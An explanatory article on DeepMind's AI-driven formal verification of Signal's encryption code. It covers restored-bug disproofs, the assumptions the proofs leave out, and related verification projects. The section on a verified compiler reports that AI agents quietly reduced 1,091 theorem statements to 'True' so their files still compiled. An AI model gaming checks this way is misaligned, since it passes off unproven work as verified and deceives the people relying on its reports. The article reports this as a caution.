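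Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that AI can make formal verification, long too expensive for most software, practical for real-world systems. The Signal project is good evidence that formal verification no longer needs years of expert labour. Whether an ordinary software company could afford it depends on the computing bill. Antipov considers it an open question whether the same method would work as quickly on other large programs.

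## Two restored bugs and the gaps found in an earlier proof

Experts reviewed every specification, but even a careful reader can approve a theorem that holds for both correct and faulty programs. Testing the theorem on a program with a known fault can expose this problem. DeepMind's researchers restored two real bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, in an isolated copy of the code, and in both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*.

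Antipov describes the two bugs in general terms. One made the program save an unsafe session state. The phone derives a chat's later keys from this state, so an error in it can do harm long after it is saved. The other bug broke a check on a public key when two users reconnected.

EconoTimes reports that each bug violated a symbolic theorem but doesn't specify which theorem or whether both bugs violated the same one.

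### A failed proof and a disproof

Accounts of the test differ in how strong a result they describe. Schneier quotes a WIRED article, which reported that AlphaProof Code had identified known vulnerabilities in older versions of Signal and had shown that the protocol "could not be formally verified". The other reports describe a stronger result, a proof that the theorem is false for the faulty program. WIRED's wording is compatible with such a proof, since a false theorem can't be verified, but it could also mean that the agents tried to prove the theorem and failed.

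Failing to find a proof is weak evidence that none exists. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent may fail because it runs out of time, splits a theorem into unhelpful lemmas, or lacks an assumption it needs.

A proof about machine code can also break for reasons unrelated to the bug. Restoring a bug means recompiling the program, and the old proof would probably stop working even if the programmer had only reworded an error message. A broken proof therefore shows only that the file has changed.

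A disproof doesn't have this weakness. Suppose that a programmer leaves the tag check out of the toy protocol, so that Bob's program prints every message it receives. In Lean, the theorem about the sound program and the disproof for the faulty one might look like this (an illustration with invented names, not DeepMind's statements):

```lean
theorem authentic (t : Trace) (m : Message) (h : RunOf soundBob t) :
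    BobAccepts t m → AliceSent t m

theorem not_authentic : ∃ (t : Trace) (m : Message),
    RunOf faultyBob t ∧ BobAccepts t m ∧ ¬ AliceSent t m
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ¬ means "not". To prove `not_authentic`, an agent must supply a specific trace and message. It could choose a trace in which Alice sends nothing and the attacker delivers "hello" with a tag of eight zeros. It must then prove that the faulty program can run this way, that Bob accepts "hello", and that Alice never sent it. The kernel checks all three parts, so nobody has to trust the agent's opinion that the program is unsafe or wonder whether a more capable agent could have proved `authentic`.

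A disproof is usually much shorter than a security proof, because it follows a single run while a security proof covers every possible run. However, a disproof must show that the program itself takes every step of that run. A security proof can instead use a model that allows more than the program does, because a guarantee proved for the model also applies to the program. An attack on such a model may not work on the program. For example, it might depend on delivering message 5 before message 4, which the model allows but the program rejects.

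EconoTimes says the restored bugs were in test binaries, which suggests that the disproofs concerned compiled code. News reports don't explain how the agents connected the instructions in those binaries to the symbolic theorems.

### What two known bugs can show

The disproofs also help check the specifications, where mistakes are hardest to catch. No agent could have disproved Draft B, the nearly worthless statement of forward secrecy in the earlier example, even for a program that keeps all its old keys. That failure would have given the reviewers good reason to reread the draft. A theorem with contradictory assumptions can't be disproved either, so the same test exposes it.

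A theorem that holds for the current build and fails for a build with a bug must rule something out. The comparison works best when the bug is the only difference between the two builds. An old release of libsignal would differ in many other ways, and one of those might be why the theorem failed. Programmers use the same idea, called mutation testing, to check how good their tests are. They change a line of a working program and see whether any test fails.

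This evidence covers only the theorems that the bugs violated. The project produced ten theorems, but the reports mention disproofs only of symbolic ones and describe no similar test of the computational ones. The restored-bug test could therefore have missed a weak definition in a computational theorem.

Two successes out of two are also too few to give a good estimate of how often the agents would detect a bug. If the researchers had drawn the two bugs at random from all those that could violate the theorems, a system that detects half of such bugs would detect both a quarter of the time, and one that detects 30 per cent would detect both about one time in eleven. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result would show only that the detection rate is above about 22 per cent.

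The researchers chose bugs that violate theorems they had already written. A bug in group chats would have been no use for the test, since no theorem covers group chats. Libsignal's source code and old fixes are public, so both bugs may have been in the AI models' training data. News reports don't say whether the researchers told the agents where to look. Finding a fault is much easier if you know where it lies than if you have to work out why a proof about 140,000 instructions fails.

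A more demanding test would have outsiders prepare the builds. They could plant new bugs in some, make harmless changes to others, and not reveal which were which until the agents had answered. Without the harmless changes, a system that labelled every altered build insecure would get a perfect score. The kernel prevents this when agents must submit disproofs, but an agent could still give up on a harmless build. Even twenty correct disproofs for twenty planted bugs would support only a detection rate above about 86 per cent.

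The proofs about the current program don't depend on the agents' skill at finding bugs, so none of this weakens them. The detection rate matters when agents are given a program that may be faulty and have to find what is wrong with it. The two restored bugs show that AlphaProof Code can do this at least sometimes, for mistakes made in real code.

### No new flaws in the code the proofs cover

The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they examined. This finding is more informative than it would be in an ordinary security review, where the reviewer may have looked in the wrong place or given up too early. Here the agents finished the proofs, so a flaw that broke one of the proved guarantees would contradict a theorem that Lean's kernel had accepted.

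The finding concerns only the properties stated in the theorems. For example, a program could lose every tenth message from an honest sender and still satisfy every theorem about secrecy and authentication.

The conditions in the theorems also matter. When agents get stuck because a program has a weakness, the researchers can either report the flaw or add a condition that excludes the case. Adding a condition is often right, as with the limit on the attacker in post-compromise security, but it could also hide a real flaw among the theorem's assumptions. There is no sign that this happened here, and DeepMind has published its specifications, so cryptographers can check for conditions that seem hard to justify.

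The anoni.net community looked for a reproduction by other researchers and had found none by 14 November, four days after the announcement. Anyone with a computer can run the published proofs through a checker, but experts need more than four days to judge whether the specifications describe the right attacker. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, who co-wrote the PQXDH specification, said that the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees.

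### Fifteen faults in a written argument

Antipov reports that the team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier scholarly analysis of the Double Ratchet, and that none of them were in the code Signal uses. Signal therefore had nothing to patch.

In the article, Antipov doesn't name the analysis, describe its individual faults, say whether its conclusions still hold, or mention a reply from the researchers who wrote it. Several groups have analysed the Double Ratchet, so the description could fit more than one work.

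The number 15 is hard to interpret without those details because faults in a proof can have very different consequences. The following examples show the range using the toy proofs from earlier sections, and none comes from the analysis itself.

The mildest kind of gap is an unjustified step that can be repaired. In the key chain proof, for example, an author might replace CK2 and MK2 with random values before CK1 and MK1. The steps don't work in that order, but swapping them repairs the proof, and the theorem still holds with the same bound of 2ε.

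An error in a bound can do more damage. If the author of the toy protocol's reduction forgot the factor *q*, the number of messages the attacker delivers, the bound would be wrong by a factor of a million for an attacker who delivers a million messages:

```
                     without the factor q       with the factor q
8-byte tags          1 in 18 quintillion        1 in 18 trillion
4-byte tags          1 in 4.3 billion           1 in 4,300
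```

With eight-byte tags the corrected theorem is still reassuring. With four-byte tags, the mistake would have hidden a serious risk.

In the worst case, the theorem itself is false. An author might overlook the forged-prekey attack and claim that a handshake always stays secret from a thief who has only Bob's identity key. The author would then have to change the claim, because no repair to the proof could make it true. One such error could overturn a paper's main conclusion, while even fifteen faults of the first kind could leave all its conclusions intact.

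False claims of this sort have caused trouble before. OCB2, a method of encrypting and authenticating messages, had a published security proof and became part of an international standard. In 2018, about fourteen years after its publication, cryptographers found an error in the proof and used it to forge messages. The design was insecure, so even a correct implementation was insecure. An error in a written proof can therefore affect people who never read it, although it usually doesn't.

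A project like DeepMind's could be expected to find such faults, because written proofs leave out steps that expert readers are supposed to fill in. "The other case is similar" is a common sentence in cryptography papers, and it is normally true. Lean requires a proof of the other case too, so whoever formalises the argument has to write it out and sometimes finds that it needs a different argument. Lean's kernel checked the agents' disproofs of the faulty builds. Antipov doesn't report whether the 15 faults were also confirmed this way, or whether some of them are a reader's judgement that a passage is incomplete, which the original authors might reasonably dispute.

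DeepMind's theorems don't contain the gaps found in the earlier proof. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the project partly built on earlier formal verification of Signal that people had done without AI. A team can reuse the plan of an older proof even if it has gaps, because each borrowed step still has to pass the Lean kernel's check. An unjustified step would have stopped the new proof until an agent found a justification or another route. The kernel can't check whether a definition describes what it is meant to, so borrowed definitions would need as careful a review as new ones.

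## What the proofs assume and leave out

The trusted computing base is everything that the proof doesn't establish but that must be correct for its conclusion to hold of the real program. Chaudhuri and colleagues devote a section of their write-up to it and measure one part, the 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics. A conclusion about a running program also depends on Lean, the operating system and the cryptographic functions the program calls.

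### The trusted computing base

An error in a security specification does the most damage because no later step is certain to reveal it. The agents prove the wrong statement, the kernel accepts the proof, and users get a weaker guarantee than they think. The experts' review, the disproofs for the two restored bugs, and the rule that a proof counts only if it proves the approved specification all reduce this risk.

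Six weeks before DeepMind's announcement, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argued in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells such services, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But DeepMind's project fits their argument, since the experts' time went into the statements.

If the AArch64 semantics contained an error, the theorems would hold for a processor that behaves differently from the real one. For example, w1 is the name for the lower 32 bits of the 64-bit register x1, and when an instruction writes to w1, the processor sets the upper 32 bits of x1 to zero. Suppose the semantics wrongly left those upper bits unchanged, and x1 held eight secret random bytes when the program copied w1 onto itself. All 64 secret bits would survive in the semantics, but only 32 would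 survive on the chip, so an attacker would have 4.3 billion values to try instead of 18 quintillion.

The opposite mistake, allowing the upper half to take any value in the semantics, is less dangerous. The agents might then fail to prove a true theorem about what the program accepts, but they couldn't prove a false one. Researchers can catch both mistakes by running the same instructions on a chip and in the model and comparing the registers, as the tests in LNSym do. News reports don't describe how DeepMind's team tested its semantics.

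The proof also assumes that the 560 KB of code copied into Lean matches the program file. If the copy differed, the theorems would be about a different program. Comparing the two byte by byte shows whether they match.

A bug in Lean's kernel could cause it to accept a false theorem. The bug would affect these proofs only if one of them contained a false step that it caused the kernel to accept, and sceptics can recheck the proofs with an independent kernel. Such a step is a little more likely with AI agents than with human authors, because agents try huge numbers of odd arguments and keep whatever the kernel accepts.

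The operating system loads the program, gives it memory and supplies random bytes. If Linux let another program write to the same memory, a key could change between two instructions, which a model of a single program normally rules out. If Linux supplied the same "random" bytes twice, the equation *o* = F(*s*, *i*, *r*) would still hold, but the bound on the attacker's success would no longer apply, because it depends on every value of *r* being equally likely. Repeated bytes are a known hazard of copying a running virtual machine, because both copies may continue from the same internal state. Stating these assumptions in Lean lets reviewers see them, but making them more likely to be true requires separate work on the operating system.

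DeepMind's proofs also assume that the code of the cryptographic functions is correct, because they use a specification of each function in place of its code. If the library's Diffie-Hellman function ignored its inputs and always returned 7, Alice and Bob would still agree on every key, and every message would decrypt. Lean would still accept the proofs, because they assume from the specification that the function returns *abG*.

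Other projects can fill part of this gap. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, whose agents verified curve25519-dalek, a library of elliptic-curve functions that Signal uses. The agents did this in hours without changing the library's executable code, after people had supplied a contract for each public function and a trusted library of mathematical facts. The proof covers the portable version of curve25519-dalek but not the faster versions that use a processor's vector instructions. It also applies to Rust source code, so combining it with DeepMind's theorems would require trusting the compiler for that part of the file and checking that the two specifications of each function agree.

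### Sound primitives and conditional proofs

Correct code gives no protection if the algorithm it carries out is weak. DeepMind's proofs assume that the primitives are sound, so each theorem has the form "if the primitives are secure, then the protocol is". For the toy protocol, the reasoning goes like this:

```
Theorem       if nobody can forge a tag, Bob accepts only messages that Alice sent
Assumption    nobody can forge a tag
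Conclusion    Bob accepts only messages that Alice sent
```

Lean checks the first line. The evidence for the second is that many capable people have tried and failed to forge tags, but a later attempt could succeed.

If somebody broke a primitive that a theorem depends on, the theorem would remain true and its proof would still pass Lean's kernel. But the theorem would no longer support the conclusion that the protocol is secure. This happened in 2022 to proofs that relied on SIKE, a post-quantum KEM that had reached a late round of the US government's selection of new standards. Two researchers recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core.

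Many weaknesses are milder than that, and they affect the two sets of proofs differently. Suppose that a new method raises a forger's chance per attempt from 2^-64 to 2^-40. In the computational version of the toy theorem, the upper limit on the chance of success for a forger who delivers a million messages rises from 1 in 18 trillion to 1 in a million, which is still usable. The symbolic version assumes that forging is impossible, so after the discovery its assumption is false and it gives no limit.

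### Timing and key generation

DeepMind's proofs exclude side channels, such as the time a program takes or the power it draws. An illustration shows how much such a leak can matter. The toy program compared two eight-byte tags in one instruction, but another program might compare them one byte at a time and stop at the first difference:

```
correct tag      4F 91 22 C8 05 7A E3 10
first forgery    00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00    stops after 1 byte
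second forgery   4F 00 00 00 00 00 00 00    stops after 2 bytes
```

A forger who can measure the timing difference tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest, and moves on to the second. With exact measurements, the whole tag takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts instead of 18 quintillion. In practice, network delays blur the measurements, so the forger has to repeat them. Both programs accept the same tags, so any theorem about which messages Bob accepts holds for both.

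Proving that a program doesn't leak secrets through timing requires comparing two runs. The usual condition is that runs differing only in their secrets execute the same instructions and use the same memory addresses. Mazzucato and colleagues include constant-time behaviour among the security properties of interest for their machine-code logic. Nasrabadi also deals with microarchitectural leaks, which come from the techniques processors use to run faster. The compiled file is a good place to look for timing leaks, since a compiler can turn harmless source code into instructions whose timing depends on a key. Leaving timing leaks out was therefore a choice DeepMind made about the size of the project, and a later project could include at least some of them.

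All the guarantees depend on keys that the attacker can't guess, so a fault in key generation could defeat them all at once. Between 2006 and 2008, the Linux distribution Debian shipped a faulty version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Its random numbers depended on little more than the ID number that the operating system gave the running program. It could generate only about 32,000 different keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A program that used one of these keys could be insecure even if it followed its protocol perfectly.

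### Group chats and linked devices

DeepMind's researchers left group messaging for future work. Signal's groups use a different scheme, in which each member creates a chain key and sends it to the others through one-to-one sessions. The member can then encrypt each message once for the whole group. Theorems about one-to-one sessions could help show that the chain keys arrive safely, but groups raise additional problems. For instance, when Carol leaves a group, the others must replace their chain keys, or she could go on decrypting their messages.

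The proofs also don't cover accounts with several devices. A Signal user can link a laptop to the account on their phone, and Alice's phone then encrypts each message separately for every device on Bob's account. Antipov points to a known attack in which somebody links an outside device to a protected chat without breaking any cryptography. Suppose Bob scans a QR code that looks to him like a group invitation but links an attacker's laptop to his account. Alice's phone then sets up a session with that laptop. The one-to-one guarantees can all hold for this session, but the attacker still reads the messages because the laptop is one of its two ends.

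The theorems have the same limitation if a server gives Alice the wrong identity key for Bob. Signal introduced Automatic Key Verification in August 2026 to deal with that problem, but Antipov says AlphaProof Code did not assess how the feature works in the finished app.

### From the test program to the apps

DeepMind's researchers did not verify the Android and iOS apps directly. They expect the results to apply to the apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*.

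The verified file is a command-line program for Linux, so its machine code can't be identical to the code in Signal's phone apps. Most Android phones and all iPhones have ARM processors, but their builds use different system libraries, and the compiler may arrange the instructions differently. The researchers expect the result to carry over to the apps because they share Rust source code with the test program, but no theorem covers that inference.

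The inference is fairly strong. The two restored bugs were mistakes in libsignal's source code, and a mistake of that kind usually appears in every build. Since the proof succeeded for the test program, the source code it shares with the apps probably contains no such mistake. For a guarantee to fail only on an iPhone, the cause would have to be a compiler error specific to that build, a setting that changes how the code behaves, or code written for only one platform.

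The assurance is weaker for the code around the library. Libsignal leaves storage to the app, which loads a session record, passes it to the library and saves the updated version. If an app restored yesterday's session records from a backup, chain keys that the library had replaced would be back on the phone, and a thief could use them to decrypt recorded messages, even though libsignal had not changed. An app also runs libsignal in the same memory as code that displays pictures and plays videos. A bug in the video code could let an attacker read the keys directly, a risk that is absent from a test program without that code.

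Applying a guarantee from one version of libsignal to a later one also requires an inference, because any change between the two could break it. *From Specs to Apps* (2026), a study of models of Signal and WhatsApp, cites libsignal 0.88.1, and by November 2026 DeepMind had verified version 0.105.4.

The proof didn't cover WhatsApp's software, so it doesn't support the claim about WhatsApp in the 9to5Mac news headline "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure". Antipov adds that an independent study in 2026 found differences between libsignal and WhatsApp Web's implementation.

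### An attacker on the phone

A commenter on Schneier's blog objected: "If you don't have end-point security, you've got worse than nothing." The end points are the phones, where messages must appear unencrypted so that people can read them. Clive Robinson, who had also asked who would read the proofs, agreed, and argued that an operating system can copy the text from the screen and send it elsewhere. Whether this affects a theorem depends on what the attacker does:

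| What the attacker does | What follows from the theorems |
|---|---|
| Controls the network and Signal's servers | The attacker can't read the messages, provided that Alice and Bob have each other's real identity keys |
| Copies the keys once, then loses access to the phone | Later messages become secret again if the attacker doesn't interfere with the next key update |
| Copies the keys again after every update | New messages have no protection |
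| Reads the screen | The encryption works, and the attacker reads the text anyway |
| Writes messages in Alice's app | Bob's phone correctly accepts them as coming from Alice's phone |

Phones do get hacked, so a proof about encryption doesn't show that a conversation is private. This objection doesn't refute any of the theorems, though, and post-compromise security exists because of such hacks.

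End-to-end encryption stops whoever controls the server from reading everybody's messages at once. An attacker has to break into phones or trick their owners one by one instead, which is slower and easier to notice, so "worse than nothing" goes too far. Robinson has a better point when he complains that people discuss the strong links of a chain and neglect the whole. Further proof that the encryption is sound changes very little for somebody whose phone an intelligence agency can hack. He proposes encrypting on a separate device, so that hacking the connected phone yields only ciphertext, but he concedes that people won't give up the convenience of having everything in one place.

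### Reactions to the announcement

Ehren Kret of Signal said the verification increased his confidence in the code's privacy protections, according to EconoTimes. Kret co-wrote the PQXDH specification, so he is not a neutral judge, but he claimed only to be more confident, and only in the code, which is what DeepMind examined.

Schneier, a cryptographer, wrote only that the work "seems like a good thing" and did not assess the specifications. A reader of his blog using the name Rontea praised the project's speed and expected full applications and large codebases to be the real challenge.

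*DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, disputes the popular reading that DeepMind proved Signal free of bugs. It lists crashes, memory leaks and the Signal app itself among the things that nobody checked. Ganglani is right that a secrecy theorem permits crashes. An attacker who could crash Bob's program with a malicious message could keep him offline without learning anything he wrote. A memory leak, in which a program holds on to memory it no longer needs, would also reveal nothing by itself.

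But some memory errors can let an attacker take control of a program, not just crash it. If an over-long message could overwrite the test program's memory in this way, its sender could make the program send out its keys. The secrecy theorem would then be false for that file, and the agents could not have proved it. The proofs therefore rule out this kind of attack on the test program, except through the cryptographic functions, whose code the proofs assume is correct.

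## Other ways to connect a protocol proof to code

DeepMind's chain of proof begins with security theorems about Signal and ends at the instructions of one compiled file. It assumes that the processor, the operating system and the cryptographic functions work correctly. Most other projects stop at a higher level, and those that reach machine code verified different programs or proved different properties. Where a proof stops matters because a mistake below that level can break the security guarantee even though the proof is valid.

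### Proofs about the design alone

*A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol* (Katriel Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, 2017) was the first security analysis of Signal's key agreement and Double Ratchet. By then, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, each with at least a billion users, had adopted the protocol. Its proofs concern a mathematical description of Signal, so anyone who relies on them for a real phone is trusting all of the phone's software.

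PQXDH was analyzed much sooner. Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, had machine-checked proofs within a month of the protocol's publication. They used ProVerif for the symbolic model and CryptoVerif for the computational model. The CryptoVerif proof is stronger than DeepMind's computational theorems in one respect, because it covers an attacker who records a handshake and gets a quantum computer later. It assumes that the KEM resists quantum computers and that nobody could forge signatures when the handshake took place.

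The analysis also found an attack that the specification allowed but Signal's code did not. The specification was vague about how to encode keys as bytes. If a curve key and a KEM key could have the same encoding, a malicious server could send Alice one of Bob's signed curve keys where she expects a KEM key. The signature would be genuine, but Alice would run the KEM on a value that isn't a KEM key, and the attacker could probably guess the resulting secret. Libsignal prevented this because the two kinds of key have different lengths and the library puts a byte identifying the algorithm in front of each. Signal then changed the specification to require distinct encodings.

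A model can also be safer than the program. Bhargavan and colleagues modeled each user with two identity keys, one for signatures and one for Diffie-Hellman, although a real phone uses a single key pair for both. If sharing the key pair caused a weakness, their computational proof would not reveal it.

Design analysis can still help find bugs in code. Cheval and colleagues found three attacks on the Double Ratchet's forward secrecy and confirmed that two of them worked against the main implementation. Signal's developers fixed all three problems. But the researchers had to examine the implementation separately to learn which attacks worked there.

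### SPQR: proofs of the design and proofs of the code

Signal brought in Cryspen at the start of SPQR's design. Signal's engineers learned to edit the ProVerif models themselves, so they could try a change and see whether it broke a security property. The models are in the same repository as the Rust code, and ProVerif rechecks them as part of Signal's automated tests.

To verify the code, Cryspen used hax, which translates Rust into F*, a proof language comparable to Lean. The F* proofs show that the core of SPQR never panics (stops with an error) and meets some correctness goals. These proofs also run automatically and flag changes that break an expected condition.

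But no theorem joins the two sets of proofs. If an engineer introduced a bug that made the program reuse an old KEM secret, the ProVerif proof would still pass because the model hasn't changed, and the proof that the code never panics would still pass because reusing a secret doesn't cause a panic. In October 2025 Cryspen wrote that verifying the full Signal codebase was "still some distance away".

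Hax offers a way to narrow this gap by sending one Rust program to several provers, including ProVerif, so that the protocol model can come from the code itself (Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues, *hax*). Slides from the OpenSSL Conference present BERT13, a verified Rust implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. They also explain that such work was rare because each verified TLS component took many student-years, with 90 per cent of the time spent on memory safety for C and assembly.

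### Translating Rust into Lean

Signal Shot is a project by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. It aims to verify Signal's software in Lean from the protocol down to the Rust code. Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation begin with abstract models of the protocols and the attacker, covering PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR. Seven months before DeepMind's announcement, *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) set out the plan for the code, which is to translate the Rust with a tool called Aeneas and then prove in Lean that it is correct.

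De Moura's evidence that AI could do this was a Lean version of zlib, a widely used C compression library. A general-purpose AI wrote the Lean version and proved that decompression recovers the original data for inputs under a gigabyte. That theorem is about the Lean program, so it doesn't rule out a bug in the C code that people run. Aeneas is meant to avoid that problem by translating the existing program.

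Microsoft has used Aeneas on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. A simplified piece of its code for ML-KEM, the standardised version of Kyber, shows what the theorems are like. The function reduces a number *x* to its remainder on division by 3,329, without using a slow division instruction:

```
quotient = x · 1,290,168 / 2^32, rounded down
result   = x − quotient · 3,329
```

For *x* = 5,000, the product is 6,450,840,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671, which is correct. The theorem covers every *x* below 6,658 and shows that no step overflows. Some upper limit is necessary because the first product no longer fits in 64 bits once *x* passes about 14 trillion.

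*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports about 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 to one. Aeneas generated about 30,000 of the Lean lines. The core specifications, which people must review against the published standards, are 2,827 lines long. At first, the team needed about six months for one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, specifying, writing and verifying another whole algorithm took about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review.

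These theorems do not model an attacker. They show that the code computes what the standard specifies, and DeepMind's proofs assume this about the cryptographic functions. But a proof about SymCrypt does not apply to Signal's KEM, which comes from a different library.

The SymCrypt proofs rely on the compiler, the translation tools, and some hand-written descriptions of code that Aeneas can't translate. For example, one function erases secrets from memory, using raw memory addresses so that the compiler doesn't remove the erasure. Aeneas doesn't support raw addresses, so the team added an axiom that the function sets every element to zero.

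Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) also ran into these limits in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* when Aeneas couldn't translate a generic function from a production library. They wrote a simpler version for one type of number and verified that instead. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the simpler one. They plan to take part in Signal Shot, where the same workaround would leave a gap between the theorem and Signal's code.

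### Criticism of translation tools

If a translator changes a program's meaning, Lean or F* will check a correct proof about the wrong program. Suppose a translator turned 64-bit addition into addition of unlimited whole numbers. An agent could then prove that a message counter always grows, even though the real counter would return to 0 after 2^64 − 1.

In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) argues that hax has faults of this general kind. He examined its 35 transformation stages and the F* libraries behind it, and identified three classes of gap between the Rust source and the F* version, including cases where the translation distorts the program. Because of a related analysis, Klaus and colleagues limited their own use of hax to simple functions with bounded loops. Kobeissi's criticism doesn't cover Aeneas, but Aeneas has the same place in the chain, and its users also have to trust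 the translation.

Kobeissi's other paper, *Verification Theatre* (2026), lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with formal verification, one of them Cryspen's libcrux, which SPQR uses. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover. One of these nine was a byte-order error that caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. In an error of this kind, one part of a program might write the number 1 as the bytes 01 00 and another part might read them as 256.

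*The Verification Facade* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, reports sixteen defects across six projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. These are worse than bugs in unverified code because they are faults in the verification itself.

Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* concedes that a proof about F* code isn't an unconditional proof about the deployed program, since users still depend on compilers, system libraries and unverified code. That is a fair answer to the nine bugs outside the proofs, provided that users can easily find out what the proofs don't cover, but it doesn't address the charge of false proofs.

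DeepMind's approach avoids the translators, but it might not have caught the byte-order bug, because its proofs don't cover the KEM library's code either.

### CryptoBap: extracting a protocol from machine code

CryptoBap, the framework in Nasrabadi's thesis, also starts from the compiled program. Instead of proving that the program matches a model written in advance, it derives a model from the instructions. It runs the code with symbols in place of actual values and records what happens on each path. For the toy protocol, in which Bob's program compares a received tag *t* with the correct one, this gives two paths:

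```
if t = MAC(k, m)    print m
if t ≠ MAC(k, m)    reject
```

Together they form a model of Bob that a tool such as ProVerif can analyse. If the compiler had dropped the comparison, the extracted model would print *m* on every path, and ProVerif would find the forgery. Loops are harder because each extra pass creates another path. CryptoBap handles only loops with a bounded number of passes.

Like DeepMind's project, CryptoBap connects machine code to protocol-level security properties. Programs analysed with it include TinySSH, a small server for remote logins, and an implementation of WireGuard, a VPN protocol that Linux has supported since 2020.

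CryptoBap requires more trust than DeepMind's chain in the steps between the machine code and the protocol proof. Its method has been proved sound, but its results also depend on the software that carries out the method and passes the model to ProVerif. If that software missed a path on which Bob's program prints a forged message, the model would lack the flaw and ProVerif would verify it. In DeepMind's chain, Lean's kernel would reject a proof that left out a path.

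### Checking the real apps while they run

All the approaches so far leave out the apps that people use. *From Specs to Apps* covers two of them, Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web. It uses Tamarin, a symbolic tool similar to ProVerif, to prove authentication and the secrecy of the first root key in a model of each app's protocol. It then records each app's network messages and cryptographic operations as the app runs, and a monitor called SpecMon checks whether the model allows every recorded step.

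In the toy protocol, Bob's app might compute a tag that differs from the received one and then print the message anyway. The model's rules don't permit that, so the monitor would report a violation. In tests, the monitor detected security faults that the researchers had planted in the apps.

This works even for closed-source software. The researchers needed three person-weeks to build the WhatsApp Web model, connect the monitor and run the experiments. But their conclusion covers only the runs they observed. Monitoring would miss a fault that appears when a message arrives three days late, for example, unless somebody tested that case. The monitor also can't check how an app stores its keys, and its results depend on the software that records the steps being correct. DeepMind's theorems cover every run, but they apply to a program that, unlike WhatsApp Web, nobody uses for messaging.

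The models also confirmed a known limit on post-compromise security, which is that a single Signal session may recover from a compromise while the conversation as a whole does not. Two devices can have more than one session with each other, and the app chooses which to use, for instance after a decryption error. An attacker can still exploit how the app manages these sessions. A comparison with DeepMind's theorem on post-compromise security therefore depends on whether its formal statement covers one session or the whole conversation.

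### A verified compiler

A proof about source code could also reach machine code through a compiler that is itself proved correct. CompCert, a compiler for C, has such a proof in Rocq, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, moved its core to Lean. The theorem has roughly this form:

```
if the compiler turns program p into assembly code a,
and p has no undefined behaviour,
then everything a can do is something p allows
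```

"Undefined behaviour" means operations that the C language gives no meaning to, such as reading past the end of an array. Anyone who has proved that *p* never accepts a forged message can combine the two theorems to conclude that *a* never does either. The compiler's proof applies to every program it compiles, so a new release needs no new proof about instructions, whereas DeepMind's method needs one for each build.

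The first version of CompCert took about three person-years. The Lean version, with 4,908 separate proof obligations, took one expert directing AI agents about six weeks. An early audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove, and that the files had still compiled without errors. AlphaProof Code's gatekeeping guards against the same problem.

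The theorem doesn't cover parsing the C code or the assembling and linking that produce the final file, so users have to trust those steps. It also guarantees only that compilation preserves behaviour observable from outside the program. Overwriting an old key with zeros isn't observable, so even a verified compiler may remove the code that does it.

The main obstacle to using CompCert4Lean for Signal is that it compiles C for x86-64 processors, while libsignal is mostly Rust and DeepMind's file is for AArch64. Other verified compilers, an existing technique listed in *From Specs to Apps*, generate a program directly from a protocol model. To use one, Signal would have to replace libsignal with the generated code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* notes that engineers distrust such code because they fear they won't be able to maintain it.

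### DeepMind's claim to be first

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first "connecting protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code" of an implementation in wide use. Each part of that wording excludes some of the other work:

| Work | Security proved for a protocol? | Where the chain stops | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargavan and colleagues, PQXDH | Yes | A model of the design | None |
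| Cryspen, SPQR | Yes, for the design | The design; separate proofs cover core Rust code | Signal's own |
| SymCrypt | No | The compiler's intermediate form | Microsoft's own |
| BERT13 | Yes | Rust source code | A new implementation |
| CryptoBap | Yes | Machine code, through an extracted model | TinySSH, WireGuard and others |
| *From Specs to Apps* | Yes | The runs that the monitor observed | Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web |
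| CompCert4Lean | No | x86-64 assembly code | Any C program it accepts |

The claim is about connecting a protocol-level proof to an implementation already in wide use. SymCrypt doesn't qualify because its theorems concern single algorithms, and SPQR doesn't because its design and code have separate proofs. BERT13 does connect a protocol proof to code, but the code is a new program. Monitoring can be used on real apps, but it provides no proof about runs that nobody observed.

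CryptoBap comes closest to DeepMind's result. Its analysis of WireGuard is the strongest challenge to DeepMind's claim, because WireGuard is widely used and the analysis started from machine code. If CryptoBap analysed the same WireGuard code that people run, the claim depends on what counts as a proof. In DeepMind's work, a single kernel checks one chain of theorems from the instructions to the security property, whereas CryptoBap combines several tools. If only the first kind counts as a proof, DeepMind's claim holds against all the work in the table.

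"Unmodified" also needs a careful reading, since it describes libsignal's code and not the test program around it.

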